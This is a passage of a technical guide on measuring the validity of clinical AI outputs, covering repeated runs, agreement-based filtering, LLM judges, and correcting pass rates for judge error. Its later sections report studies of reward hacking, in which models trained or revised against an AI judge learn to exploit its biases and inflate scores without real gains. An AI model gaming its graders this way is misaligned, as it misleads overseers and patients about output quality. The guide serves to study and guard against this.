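Running the system once on 400 patients gives a more precise average than running it ten times on 200 patients, and it produces only a fifth as many outputs. Extra runs can't reduce the first term of the formula, so even unlimited runs on 200 patients would leave a standard error of 0.021. Extra verdicts help even less. Five verdicts on each of the 400 outputs would reduce the standard error by less than 0.001.

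With these variances, ten runs of one patient give about as much information as single runs of 1.4 patients. This number depends heavily on the system. For the consistent system from the start of this section, runs after the first add no information, while each run of the erratic system is as informative as a run on a new patient. In the emergency study, where most of the variance was between runs of the same case, three runs of one case gave about as much information as single runs of two cases.

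Repeats can also make sense when new patients are expensive, perhaps because a clinician has to write a reference answer for each. For a fixed budget, the most precise average comes from roughly this many runs per patient:

k = √(run variance / case variance × cost of adding a patient / cost of adding a run)

The run variance here includes noise from the judge. If adding a patient costs 20 times as much as adding a run, the NHS figures put the best number of runs per patient, k, at about 3. If the costs are equal, the calculated k is below 1, so one run per patient is best.

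Besides improving precision, repeated runs show which cases are unstable, which a single run can't do. If the system fails on a patient in 20% of runs, five runs have a 67% chance of showing a failure and ten have an 89% chance. A sensible compromise is to run every patient once and repeat a random subset of perhaps 50 patients ten times. The subset provides the variances for the formula and an estimate of all-of-k. The hospital could also repeat patients for whom an error would be especially dangerous, but it should report them separately so that they don't distort the average.

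### Counting runs as patients

A common mistake is to treat every run as a new patient when calculating a confidence interval. Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, had ten OpenAI models advise 45 real patients on whether to seek care, with ten runs per patient. With a standard prompt, the models gave the right advice in 63.3% of runs and at least once for 73.1% of cases.

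Only two of the 45 patients needed emergency care. Several models recognized both in all ten runs, and the paper reports their accuracy as 100%, with a confidence interval of 83.9% to 100%. That is the interval for 20 independent patients, but the 20 results came from two patients tested ten times each. With two patients, the same method gives 34% to 100%. Pooling all ten models narrows the published interval to 98.2% to 100%, although the data still come from the same two patients.

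Kopka and Feufel warn that the emergency results are unstable and support no conclusions about safety. In their main comparison of prompts, they avoid treating repeated runs on the same patient as independent by using a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for the similarity of those runs. For an overall average, evaluators can use a simpler method. They average each patient's runs into one number and calculate the standard error from those numbers, so 200 patients with ten runs each count as 200 observations.

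## Using agreement between runs to decide which answers to trust

Repeated runs can also help once a system is in use. When a doctor asks for a diagnosis, nobody has labelled the answer yet, but the software can run the system five times on the same case and compare the replies. A hospital might accept the answers the runs agree on and send the rest to a doctor.

Agreement between runs can be checked without a reference answer, and it helps identify right answers because a question often has one right answer and many wrong ones. Suppose a system gives the right diagnosis in 60% of its runs on a case and each of four wrong diagnoses in 10%. Two runs will both be right 36% of the time (0.6²) and will share a wrong diagnosis 4% of the time (4 × 0.1²), so when they agree, they are right 90% of the time. Agreement is weaker evidence when a system's errors are less varied. If all the wrong runs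 gave the same diagnosis, two runs would share it 16% of the time (0.4²), and agreeing runs would be right only 69% of the time.

### Taking the commonest answer

The simplest procedure is self-consistency, which keeps the most common answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used 40 samples per question to raise the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B on a set of school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Accuracy was also higher on questions where more of the samples agreed, so they suggested treating low agreement as a sign of uncertainty.

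Newer models gain less from voting. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that the improvement levelled off after a few samples and that accuracy sometimes fell with many. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), voting over 64 samples from small models lowered accuracy on most of the hard science problems. As with repeated verdicts from a judge, voting lowers accuracy wherever the most common answer is wrong. Agreement among the first few samples didn't identify these problems.

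Models that reason at length before answering may also make less varied errors. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, collected 74,944 samples from the same models with reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. Reasoning usually makes right answers more common too, so agreement may still be good evidence overall, but the remaining errors are harder to detect. Weighting answers by the model's confidence didn't beat a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, dataset and model.

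### Checking each sentence against other drafts

A discharge summary has no single final answer to count across runs, but its sentences can be checked one at a time. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) proposed checking each sentence of a text against other samples from the same prompt. In the most accurate version, a language model judges whether each of 20 samples supports the sentence. Yes counts as 0, no as 1 and an unusable reply as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. If 5 of the samples support "the patient takes warfarin" and 15 don't, the sentence scores 0.75 and may well be invented.

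The original test used 238 encyclopedia-style articles by GPT-3, in which people had labelled 1,908 sentences. About 73% contained errors. The articles' average scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the human labels, compared with at most 0.58 for measures based on GPT-3's own token probabilities. Checking against four samples worked almost as well as checking against 20. The correlation rose to 0.86 when the checker compared the sentences with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of with other samples. A hospital has the patient's record, so it should check a summary against that first and use other drafts only as a supplement.

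SelfCheckGPT can also penalize the best draft. If only one draft mentions a pending blood culture, the other 20 don't support that sentence, so it scores 1 even though it is true and important. If every draft leaves the culture out, SelfCheckGPT can't detect the omission because there is no sentence to check.

### Measuring the spread of meanings

Two answers can have the same meaning without sharing a word, so counting identical texts exaggerates disagreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, first group the answers by meaning. A language model checks whether answer A implies answer B and B implies A, and the two share a group only if both hold. Suppose five runs give these answers about the cause of a patient's breathlessness:

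| Group | Answers | Share of runs (p) |
|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | "Pulmonary embolism", "PE", "A blood clot in the lung" | 0.6 |
| Pneumonia | "Pneumonia" | 0.2 |
| Heart failure | "Heart failure" | 0.2 |

*Semantic entropy* measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) = 0.95

The entropy is 0 when all five answers mean the same thing and has a maximum of 1.61 when all five differ in meaning. These five answers score 0.95, but would score 1.61 if they weren't grouped by meaning. The calculation doesn't use the true diagnosis, so the score is the same whether the patient has an embolism, pneumonia or something else.

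This is the discrete version, which only counts answers. The full version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, which many commercial models don't provide. Both versions depend on grouping the answers sensibly. In one of the paper's examples, the software put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. It could do the same with "pneumonia" and "pneumonia of the right lower lobe".

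Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten samples per question. Its average AUC was 0.79, so a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time. Ordinary entropy, which ignores meaning, averaged 0.69.

Later results are weaker. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, retested both methods with five samples on four small Llama and Qwen models:

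| Method | AUC, question answering | AUC, news summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.59–0.66 | 0.52–0.56 |
| SelfCheckGPT, with a small model checking for contradictions | 0.63–0.74 | 0.59–0.70 |
| Token probabilities of a single answer | 0.67–0.76 | 0.54–0.64 |

Semantic entropy was hardly better than guessing on summaries, the task closest to the hospital's. On question answering, the measure that needs only one run beat it with all four models. Some of the drop since 2024 may be due to using fewer samples and to taking labels from GPT-4o-mini, an old and small judge.

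### A test on 551 hospital cases

*On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, September 2026) reports the most detailed clinical test. The system tested was an AI agent that runs on a hospital's own computers. It questioned a simulated patient, requested examination findings and test results from the real patient's record, then gave one diagnosis with its reasoning. The 551 cases came from MIMIC-IV, the successor to the MIMIC-III patient database, and covered seven conditions, including appendicitis, pneumonia and pulmonary embolism. The main analysis ran the open-weight model GLM-4.5-Air five times on each case.

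The software measured agreement by using MiniLM, a small text-similarity model, to calculate the cosine similarity between the diagnoses from each pair of runs. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical texts and near 0 for unrelated ones. A case's consistency score is the average over all pairs, and five runs give ten pairs. If four runs give the same diagnosis and the fifth gives one with a similarity of 0.4 to the others, the score is (6 × 1 + 4 × 0.4) / 10, or 0.76. The runs therefore have to be nearly unanimous for a case to reach a threshold of 0.90.

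Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judged whether each diagnosis matched the one in the record. It agreed with a panel of physicians on 167 of the 181 cases the panel reviewed. It marked the agent's diagnosis correct in 499 of the 551 cases, or 90.6%.

Consistency separated right diagnoses from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.860, compared with 0.747 for the probability the model gave to the words of its diagnosis. Consistency was also the best predictor of whether a diagnosis was right for the three other models Zhang and colleagues tried. A measure resembling semantic entropy ranked the cases much as consistency did but was slightly less accurate.

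The team then simulated a policy of accepting a diagnosis only if its consistency was at least 0.90:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 269 | 3 | 272 |
| Referred to a doctor | 230 | 49 | 279 |
| Total | 499 | 52 | 551 |

The share of cases accepted is called the *coverage*. Here it was 49.4%, and the accepted diagnoses were 98.9% accurate. Referral caught 49 of the 52 errors, but doctors would have had to review about half the patients, and 82% of those patients' diagnoses were already correct. A stricter threshold accepts fewer errors and refers more patients. With the model's probability as the measure, a threshold of 0.98 gave a coverage of only 22.5% and an accuracy of 97.6%.

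Three errors in 272 cases is a rate of 1.1%, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is 3.2%. For every 1,000 accepted diagnoses, the hospital should expect about 11 errors and allow for as many as 32. This range assumes that future patients resemble those in the study. It also doesn't account for the team comparing several thresholds on the same cases, so a threshold chosen for its good result may look better than it is.

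More runs made the same threshold stricter:

| Runs per case | Coverage | Accuracy of accepted diagnoses | Errors accepted | Upper 95% limit for the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.7% | 97.5% | 7 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 49.4% | 98.9% | 3 | 3.2% |
| 10 | 46.3% | 99.6% | 1 | 2.2% |

This is probably because each extra run is another chance for a different diagnosis to appear. Even with ten runs, one differing diagnosis with a similarity of 0.4 to the others would lower the score to 0.88. But going from five runs to ten improves the result by only two errors and takes twice as much computing. Five runs already used about five times as many tokens as one.

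### Errors that every run repeats

No threshold that Zhang and colleagues tried removed all the errors, because some wrong diagnoses were the same in nearly every run. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method doesn't cover such cases, for example when a model has learned a common misconception from its training text.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these errors in trivia and science questions. They called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples were all wrong and meant the same thing. Semantic entropy detected other errors well (AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92) but not self-consistent ones (0.36 to 0.54). This failure follows almost by definition, because an answer that never varies has zero entropy and no right answer can score lower. More worryingly, larger models made fewer of the other errors but just as many self-consistent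 ones, or slightly more. If this trend holds for newer models, agreement between runs will detect a shrinking share of their errors.

A second model may help catch errors that one model repeats across runs. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Kohli's nine judges shared errors far more often, but they had only three labels to choose from, whereas a trivia question has many possible wrong answers. For a diagnosis with a few plausible alternatives, the rate of shared errors is probably somewhere in between.

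Missing facts cause the same problem, because every run uses the same incomplete record. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* cites a survey of 32 American primary care clinics in which 13.6% of consultations lacked some clinical information. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, a patient had secretly taken a drug that caused the symptoms. The agent consistently diagnosed a thyroid-related paralysis, and more runs on the same information would probably not have uncovered the drug.

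The study's own test of missing information gave a more encouraging result, though it calls for caution. When the team withheld the history from the simulated patient, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%. Consistency also fell sharply but still separated right from wrong diagnoses, with an AUC of 0.875. The model's probabilities fell much less, and for pneumonia they rose. But the simulated patient had to invent a history and may have invented a different one in each run, which would itself make the diagnoses differ. A real record with a gap would not add this variation, because it is the same in every run.

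Some apparent errors are mistakes in the reference labels. In one case, the agent repeatedly diagnosed epiploic appendagitis, an inflammation of fatty tissue on the bowel, which was also the diagnosis in the radiology report. The label was diverticulitis because the hospital's coding system had no code for the rarer condition. In 4.4% of the 181 reviewed cases, the physicians accepted the agent's diagnosis but not the label. A wrong diagnosis can also match a wrong label and count as correct. With only three errors among the accepted cases, one or two wrong labels would change the error rate considerably.

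### Why a threshold has to be set locally

The meaning of a 0.90 threshold depends on the software that calculates the score. When Zhang and colleagues replaced MiniLM with another text-similarity model, BGE, coverage at a threshold of 0.85 rose from 62.6% to 73.9% with no gain in accuracy. The agent's temperature also changed the results, and different language models needed different thresholds to reach the same balance of coverage and accuracy.

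The results changed more on harder cases. On VivaBench, a set of 990 cases from published case reports in ten specialties, the best open-weight model was right 72.2% of the time and consistency had an AUC of 0.719. The most accurate threshold, 0.85, accepted 32.0% of cases, and 89.9% of those diagnoses were right. About one in ten accepted diagnoses was wrong, compared with one in 90 in the main test.

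Physicians reviewed ten of these consistent errors. Some were matters of timing, such as diagnosing a heart attack in a patient whose later tests revealed Takotsubo syndrome, which looks much the same at first. Others were plain mistakes, such as attributing one patient's high calcium to multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, when the cause was an overactive parathyroid gland.

A threshold can even fail for one type of question within a single dataset. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 706 questions about medical images, 15 times each. They kept only questions with an entropy of at most 0.3. (They used base-10 logarithms, in which the breathlessness example would score 0.41 instead of 0.95.)

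| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Coverage | Accuracy on the questions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.7% | 47.3% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.8% | 70.7% | 68.3% |

The paper prints 63.8% for the last figure, but its separate results for the two sets of images add up to 68.3%, which also matches the gain it reports.

Part of the improvement came from dropping hard questions. For GPT-4o, the filter kept 114 of 125 questions about the type of scan, but only 11 of 125 about what was abnormal in the image. For GPT-4.1, it kept 31 of the abnormality questions, and the model got three of them right. That is 9.7%, lower than its 12.8% on all 125, so the filter didn't help with the questions that matter most to a radiologist. Wienholt and colleagues recommend using held-back labelled cases to set the threshold separately for each model and clinical use.

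### Why average agreement isn't validity

Agreement can rank one system's answers by how likely they are to be right. But a system's average agreement can differ from θ by any amount, so it is not a reliable estimate of θ. For example, a system that gives every patient the same wrong diagnosis on every run has an agreement of 100% and a θ of 0.

Choosing the system whose answers agree most across runs can mean choosing the least accurate one. *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics*, a 2026 study of models that interpret electrocardiograms, found that the most consistent model was the least accurate and the most accurate model was the least consistent.

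Low agreement does reveal something. If each case has only one right answer, two runs can't both be right more often than they agree. If A is the share of cases on which two runs agree, it follows that:

θ ≤ √A

A system whose runs agree on 64% of cases can be right at most 80% of the time. High agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy. The upper limit doesn't apply to discharge summaries, because two summaries can differ and both be valid.

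The accuracy of the accepted answers isn't θ either. In the *Nature Medicine* study it was 98.9%, but the agent's accuracy over all 551 cases was 90.6%. To estimate θ, a hospital that refers some cases needs labels from both groups, weighted by their size:

0.494 × 98.9% + 0.506 × 82.4% = 90.6%

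## When the judge also selects or revises the outputs

A hospital can use a judge's verdicts, as well as agreement between runs, to decide which outputs to show. Developers use a judge to select or shape outputs in three main ways. In a *generate, judge and revise* loop, the system revises or replaces a draft until the judge accepts one. In *best-of-N selection*, the system writes N drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. In *rubric-based training*, developers use the judge's scores to train the model, so that it becomes more likely to write outputs that score well. All three can improve the outputs, but they also make the judge's pass rate an unreliable estimate of how many outputs are valid, because the outputs have already been chosen or shaped to pass.

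### Regenerating until the judge accepts

Suppose the hospital's software throws away every discharge summary that the judge fails and asks for a new draft until one passes. Every final summary has then passed, so the judge reports that 100% are valid. But of 1,000 first drafts the judge passes 720 valid ones and 60 invalid ones, and if later drafts are no better or worse than first drafts, the same proportions hold among the drafts it accepts later:

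true validity of the final summaries = 0.72 / 0.78 = 92.3%

The loop raised the share of valid summaries from 80% to 92.3%, cutting the number of invalid ones from 200 to 77 in every 1,000. The reported 100% overstates the true share by 7.7 points.

The inflation is much worse on hard cases. If only 30% of drafts are valid, the judge passes 27 valid and 21 invalid drafts out of 100, so 56.3% of the final summaries are valid (0.27 / 0.48). The judge's pass rate on the final summaries is still 100%, as it would be for a system that never wrote a valid summary. Because the judge has passed every final summary, valid or not, its Youden's J on them is 0 and no formula can recover θ from its pass rate.

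A real system has to stop trying at some point. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact result for a limit of N attempts:

share of patients who get a valid summary = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

Here a is the chance that a draft is valid and passes (0.72), and s is the chance that it passes, valid or not (0.78). With three attempts, 91.3% of patients get a valid summary, 7.6% get an invalid one and 1.1% get none. More attempts can't raise the share of patients who get a valid summary above a / s, the 92.3% given earlier.

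A stricter judge can raise the share of final summaries that are valid. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the result depends on the judge's ROC curve, which plots the share of valid outputs it passes against the share of invalid ones at every pass mark. Suppose 80% of drafts are valid, and the hospital raises the pass mark until the judge passes 60% of valid summaries and 5% of invalid ones. J, the difference between those two rates, falls from 0.60 to 0.55, so the judge looks slightly worse, but 98% of the final summaries are now valid (0.48 / 0.49). The hospital has to generate about two drafts per patient instead of 1.3.

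### When new drafts repeat the old mistake

These figures assume that the drafts for a patient are independent, with the same chance of being valid however the earlier ones turned out. That describes the erratic system from the section on repeated runs, which has an 80% chance of success with every patient. The consistent system always succeeds with 80% of patients and never with the rest. If the judge grades each new draft afresh, 1,000 patients give:

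| Attempt on which the judge accepts | Erratic system: valid / invalid | Consistent system: valid / invalid |
|---|---|---|
| First | 720 / 60 | 720 / 60 |
| Second | 158 / 13 | 72 / 42 |
| Third | 35 / 3 | 7 / 29 |
| None of the three | 11 patients | 69 patients |

With the consistent system, a summary accepted on the third attempt is invalid four times out of five. Retrying gives the judge more chances to pass a bad summary, so with unlimited attempts the final summaries are 80% valid, no better than without a judge. For both systems, the judge rates 100% of the final summaries as valid.

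Real systems fall in between. Iyengar found that Llama 3 8B solved 128 competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have produced at least one right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) had found the same pattern in computer programs that a set of tests accepted or rejected. Problems that needed more attempts were harder, so the tests accepted more wrong programs for them. When accepting a wrong program did harm, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if the attempts themselves took no compute. If that harm exceeded the benefit of a right program, the best number for a weak model could be zero.

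### Keeping the best of several drafts

Choosing the draft with the highest score also inflates the reported score, because it favours drafts that the judge happened to overrate. If all the drafts are equally good, the reported score rises without any benefit to the patient.

How much patients gain from selection depends on whether the judge can rank drafts of the *same* summary, which ordinary validation doesn't test. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had a judge choose among four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, because much of the overall correlation came from some prompts getting better answers than others. The judge also gave equal scores in 67% of the comparisons between two answers. Its choices achieved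 21% of a perfect judge's improvement over random choice. When there were only two answers, asking the judge to compare them directly raised that share from 21% to 61%. A hospital that plans to use a judge to select drafts should therefore have clinicians label several drafts for each patient in the calibration set.

Selection can work well when the judge has a detailed rubric for each question. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used two open-weight judges to pick answers to medical and science questions, and a separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, to score the chosen answers. On average, the chosen answers scored 7.8 points out of 100 higher than a single answer when there were four candidates, and 17.2 points higher when there were 40. Because a separate model did the scoring, these are real gains by the rubric. But the grader used the same rubrics as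 the judges, one of the judges was GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from the same family, and no clinicians checked the answers. A hospital also won't have a rubric written specially for each new patient.

### Revising with the judge's comments

The best clinical evidence on revision comes from Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*. Llama 3.1 8B turned accounts of patients' hospital stays into discharge instructions. A detector flagged statements that the account didn't support, and Llama revised them until the detector found no more or the limit on rounds ran out. The team also trained Llama to prefer the revised versions to the originals. Two clinicians, who didn't know which method had produced each text, then counted the unsupported or wrong statements and settled their differences:

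| Method | Errors found by clinicians |
|---|---|
| First draft | 29 |
| Revision without a detector | 31 |
| Revision guided by a medical-concept matcher (MedCat) | 25 |
| Revision guided by a language-model detector (MedAlign) | 22 |
| Training on revisions guided by MedCat | 15 |

Since the clinicians took no part in the loop, the improvement isn't an artefact of the detector. But the numbers are small, and a fall from 29 to 22 could easily be luck. The result from training is stronger, with unsupported statements falling from 21 to 7, but the number of statements that contradicted the patient's record stayed at eight.

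In the same study by Zhang and colleagues, one round of judge-guided revision raised the separate grader's scores in all eight comparisons, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. The judge had access to the rubric when it chose what kind of improvement to request, so some of the gain may come from hints about the rubric.

In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) report a much larger change, measured by the same checks that guided the revisions. A small model, Gemma 3 4B, wrote clinical notes from 250 synthetic conversations between doctors and patients. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked each note's facts, completeness and structure, and the software replaced only the faulty sections. The share of notes that passed rose from 26.8% for first drafts to 75.2% within three rounds and 83.2% within five. Notes that still failed were discarded or, in another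 version of the system, sent to the larger model GPT-4.1.

The only comparison available outside the loop was with the reference notes that came with the conversations, and the revised notes resembled these less. ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording, fell from 0.536 to 0.502. The notes did not necessarily get worse. Fatehi and colleagues attribute the drop to a completeness check that rewards details the reference notes leave out, and only 32.4% of the reference notes would have passed. Accepted notes also resembled the references more than rejected ones did, so the verdicts carried some information. But nothing outside the loop confirms that accuracy improved nearly as much as acceptance did. The lack of critical invented facts in the accepted notes doesn't confirm it either, because the judge rejected every note in which it found one. Fatehi and colleagues warn that acceptance isn't the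 same as validated clinical correctness.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reports an older experiment in which GPT-3.5 edited college application essays for five rounds, using comments and scores from a second copy of itself. The second copy scored the edited essays much higher than human graders did, and its scores stayed high when the graders' scores fell in the last round. A third copy, which saw each essay without the earlier drafts and comments, gave scores that stayed close to the graders'. The inflation was weaker with GPT-4 and may be weaker still with newer models. Removing the revision history from the judge's prompt is worth doing anyway because it takes little effort.

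### Training on the judge's scores

In rubric-based training, the model writes several answers to each question, a judge scores them against a rubric, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. After thousands of repetitions, the model may learn to exploit the judge's biases as well as to do what the rubric's writer wanted, a problem known as *reward hacking*. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise, and defines reward hacking as growth in the bias during training.

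This pattern has been known since 2022, when Leo Gao and colleagues trained language models against learned reward models, which predict how people would rate a text. True quality rose, peaked and then fell while the predicted rating kept rising. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues found the same pattern with medical rubrics. They trained Qwen3-8B on scores from GPT-4o-mini, a cheap 2024 model, and regularly had both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade its answers on the difficult part of HealthBench. The scores Claude gave peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while those from GPT-4o-mini kept rising, to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points.

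A judge that was lenient by a fixed amount could explain a constant gap but not a growing one. Because the gap grew, a correction the hospital works out before training will be wrong afterwards. Dropping a random half of the criteria at each step, so that the model couldn't rely on any one of them, raised Claude's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1%, but the gap between the judges was still 38 points.

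Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions and had a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check the criteria that the training judge newly credited the model with meeting. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, all three panel members rejected 39% of these criteria early in training and 65% later. Typically, the answer contained only one of two things a criterion asked for, or only implied something the judge had credited. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the share all three rejected stayed between 15% and 21%.

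A better judge didn't solve the whole problem, because the rubric was incomplete. The panel preferred the model trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of prompts when it applied the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. Training had made the answers more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. Language-model judges often favour long answers, so the panel's preference for the shorter ones here is harder to dismiss. Still, the panel was made up of language models rather than clinicians, and each result comes from a single training run.

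*ClinAlign* (2026) found that training on physician-edited rubrics raised HealthBench scores more than training on the unedited drafts. But HealthBench also uses rubrics, so its scores can't reveal faults that neither set of rubrics mentions.

Mathematics allows a cleaner test because each answer is either right or wrong. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems. The share of its answers that the model judged correct rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Other companies' models also accepted more of the wrong answers. A panel that required three model families to agree passed 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%.

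Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning step by step. When the model was allowed to reason, the gap between the pass rate and the true rate was only about 9 to 13 points. The gap cannot exceed the share of outputs that are wrong, so if a system's θ is 80%, the pass rate can overstate it by at most 20 points.

The most useful finding is that the judge passed 71.9% of wrong answers when its prompt only told it to recalculate, but 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the one under review. A discharge summary has no single right answer to commit to, but a judge could list the patient's medicines from the record before it reads the draft. This approach would need testing to see whether it works as well.

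### How to measure a system with a judge inside it

The final measurement should come from clinicians or a judge outside the loop. Clinicians are the safest choice, and they should label a random sample of the final summaries without knowing how many attempts each one took. A separate language-model judge costs less, but it may miss the same errors as the first judge, and the invalid summaries that survive the loop are the ones a judge tends to miss. The separate judge's error rates on first drafts therefore may not hold for the final summaries.

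Evaluators should use the same outside judge before and after any change. Subtracting a constant can't correct for switching judges, because the difference between two judges can vary. The judge in *MeditronFO* was stricter than OpenAI's on HealthBench's consensus criteria but more lenient elsewhere.

The hospital also needs patient records that the developers have never used, and a measure of quality that they haven't trained or tuned the system to satisfy. This measure could be a few rubric items that the developers don't see, such as one on irrelevant content, or a clinician's overall verdict without a rubric. A held-back set loses its value once developers choose between versions by their scores on it, and the hospital then has to collect a new one.

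Capping retries limits the damage when drafts repeat the same mistake. Two attempts would be a reasonable starting point for the example system, with a doctor writing the summary if both fail. The report should state how many patients needed a doctor-written summary, because leaving them out would make the system look more capable than it is.

Finally, the software should keep every rejected draft along with the judge's reasons. The raw pass rate on first drafts, 78% in the example, would reveal a decline after a software update even if the final figure stayed at 100%. Labeling a sample of rejected drafts shows how often the judge rejects valid ones. The log also shows which summaries passed only on a second or third attempt. If the system is more like the consistent one than the erratic one, clinicians will find a disproportionate share of the errors in those summaries.

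## Correcting the overall rate and stating its uncertainty

The raw pass rate on first drafts includes the judge's mistakes. If clinicians label some of those drafts, the hospital can estimate how often the judge passes invalid drafts and fails valid ones, then correct the rate. The corrected rate has a wider margin of error than the raw one and, in the running example, a wider margin than the hospital would get from the clinicians' labels alone.

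### Running the formula backwards

For the example judge, the raw pass rate is 0.30 + 0.60 × θ. Solving for θ gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimate*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for working out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. With p for the raw pass rate:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / J

(0.78 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.80

This judge's raw rate is too high when θ is below 0.75 and too low when it is above. For any judge, the point where the raw rate equals θ is:

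(1 − specificity) / [(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)]

The example judge's crossover is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. A more lenient judge, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50%, has a crossover of 0.91, so it would overrate most systems a hospital is likely to test.

The formula can also give impossible values. The example judge passes 90% of valid summaries, so a raw rate above 90% gives a θ above 1, and a raw rate below 30% gives a negative θ. Either can happen by chance, especially when clinicians have labelled very few invalid outputs. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, a 2026 audit of AI recommendation systems, checked whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For the film catalogue, it had only three labelled titles that didn't exist, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

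The formula is meant for pass rates and can give meaningless results when applied to other measures, such as accuracy. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applied it to judges' accuracy in choosing the better of two texts, and 30 of the 35 corrected values exceeded 100%. A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity would get a "corrected" accuracy of exactly 100% no matter how poor it was.

The judge's error rates also have to be measured on the same unit as the raw rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge of customer-service-style transactions that found only about a fifth of the known types of problem. That figure counts types of problem, so it can't correct a rate counted per message. Likewise, a judge's accuracy on sentences can't correct a pass rate for whole summaries. The paper also notes that when such a judge reports no errors, the true error rate could be almost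 anything.

### The margin of error

Suppose the judge grades 400 summaries, each from a different patient, and passes 78% of them. Clinicians label a separate random calibration set of 200 summaries and find 160 valid and 40 invalid. The judge passes 144 of the valid ones and fails 28 of the invalid ones, so its estimated sensitivity is 0.90 (144/160) and its estimated specificity is 0.70 (28/40).

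The usual margin for the raw rate is 1.96 × √(0.78 × 0.22 / 400), or 0.04. It covers only the luck of which 400 summaries the judge happened to grade. Lee and colleagues give a variance for the corrected rate that also covers the uncertainty in the judge's error rates:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

Here n is the number of judged outputs, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of invalid and valid outputs in the calibration set. The first term is the sampling error from judging 400 summaries. The second comes from estimating specificity on only 40 invalid summaries, and it shrinks as invalid outputs become rarer because specificity then affects fewer verdicts. The third is the corresponding term for sensitivity. The sum is divided by J² because the correction multiplies every difference, including random ones,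 by 1/J.

(0.000429 + 0.000210 + 0.000360) / 0.36 = 0.00278

The square root is 0.053, so the corrected rate is 0.80 ± 0.10. Lee and colleagues also recommend a small-sample adjustment that adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which gives an interval from 69% to 90%. In their simulations with a judge with exactly these error rates, such intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw rate almost never did except near the crossover.

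Now suppose the hospital throws the judge away. The clinicians accepted 160 of 200 randomly chosen summaries, which is already an estimate of θ:

0.80 ± 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 200) = 0.80 ± 0.055

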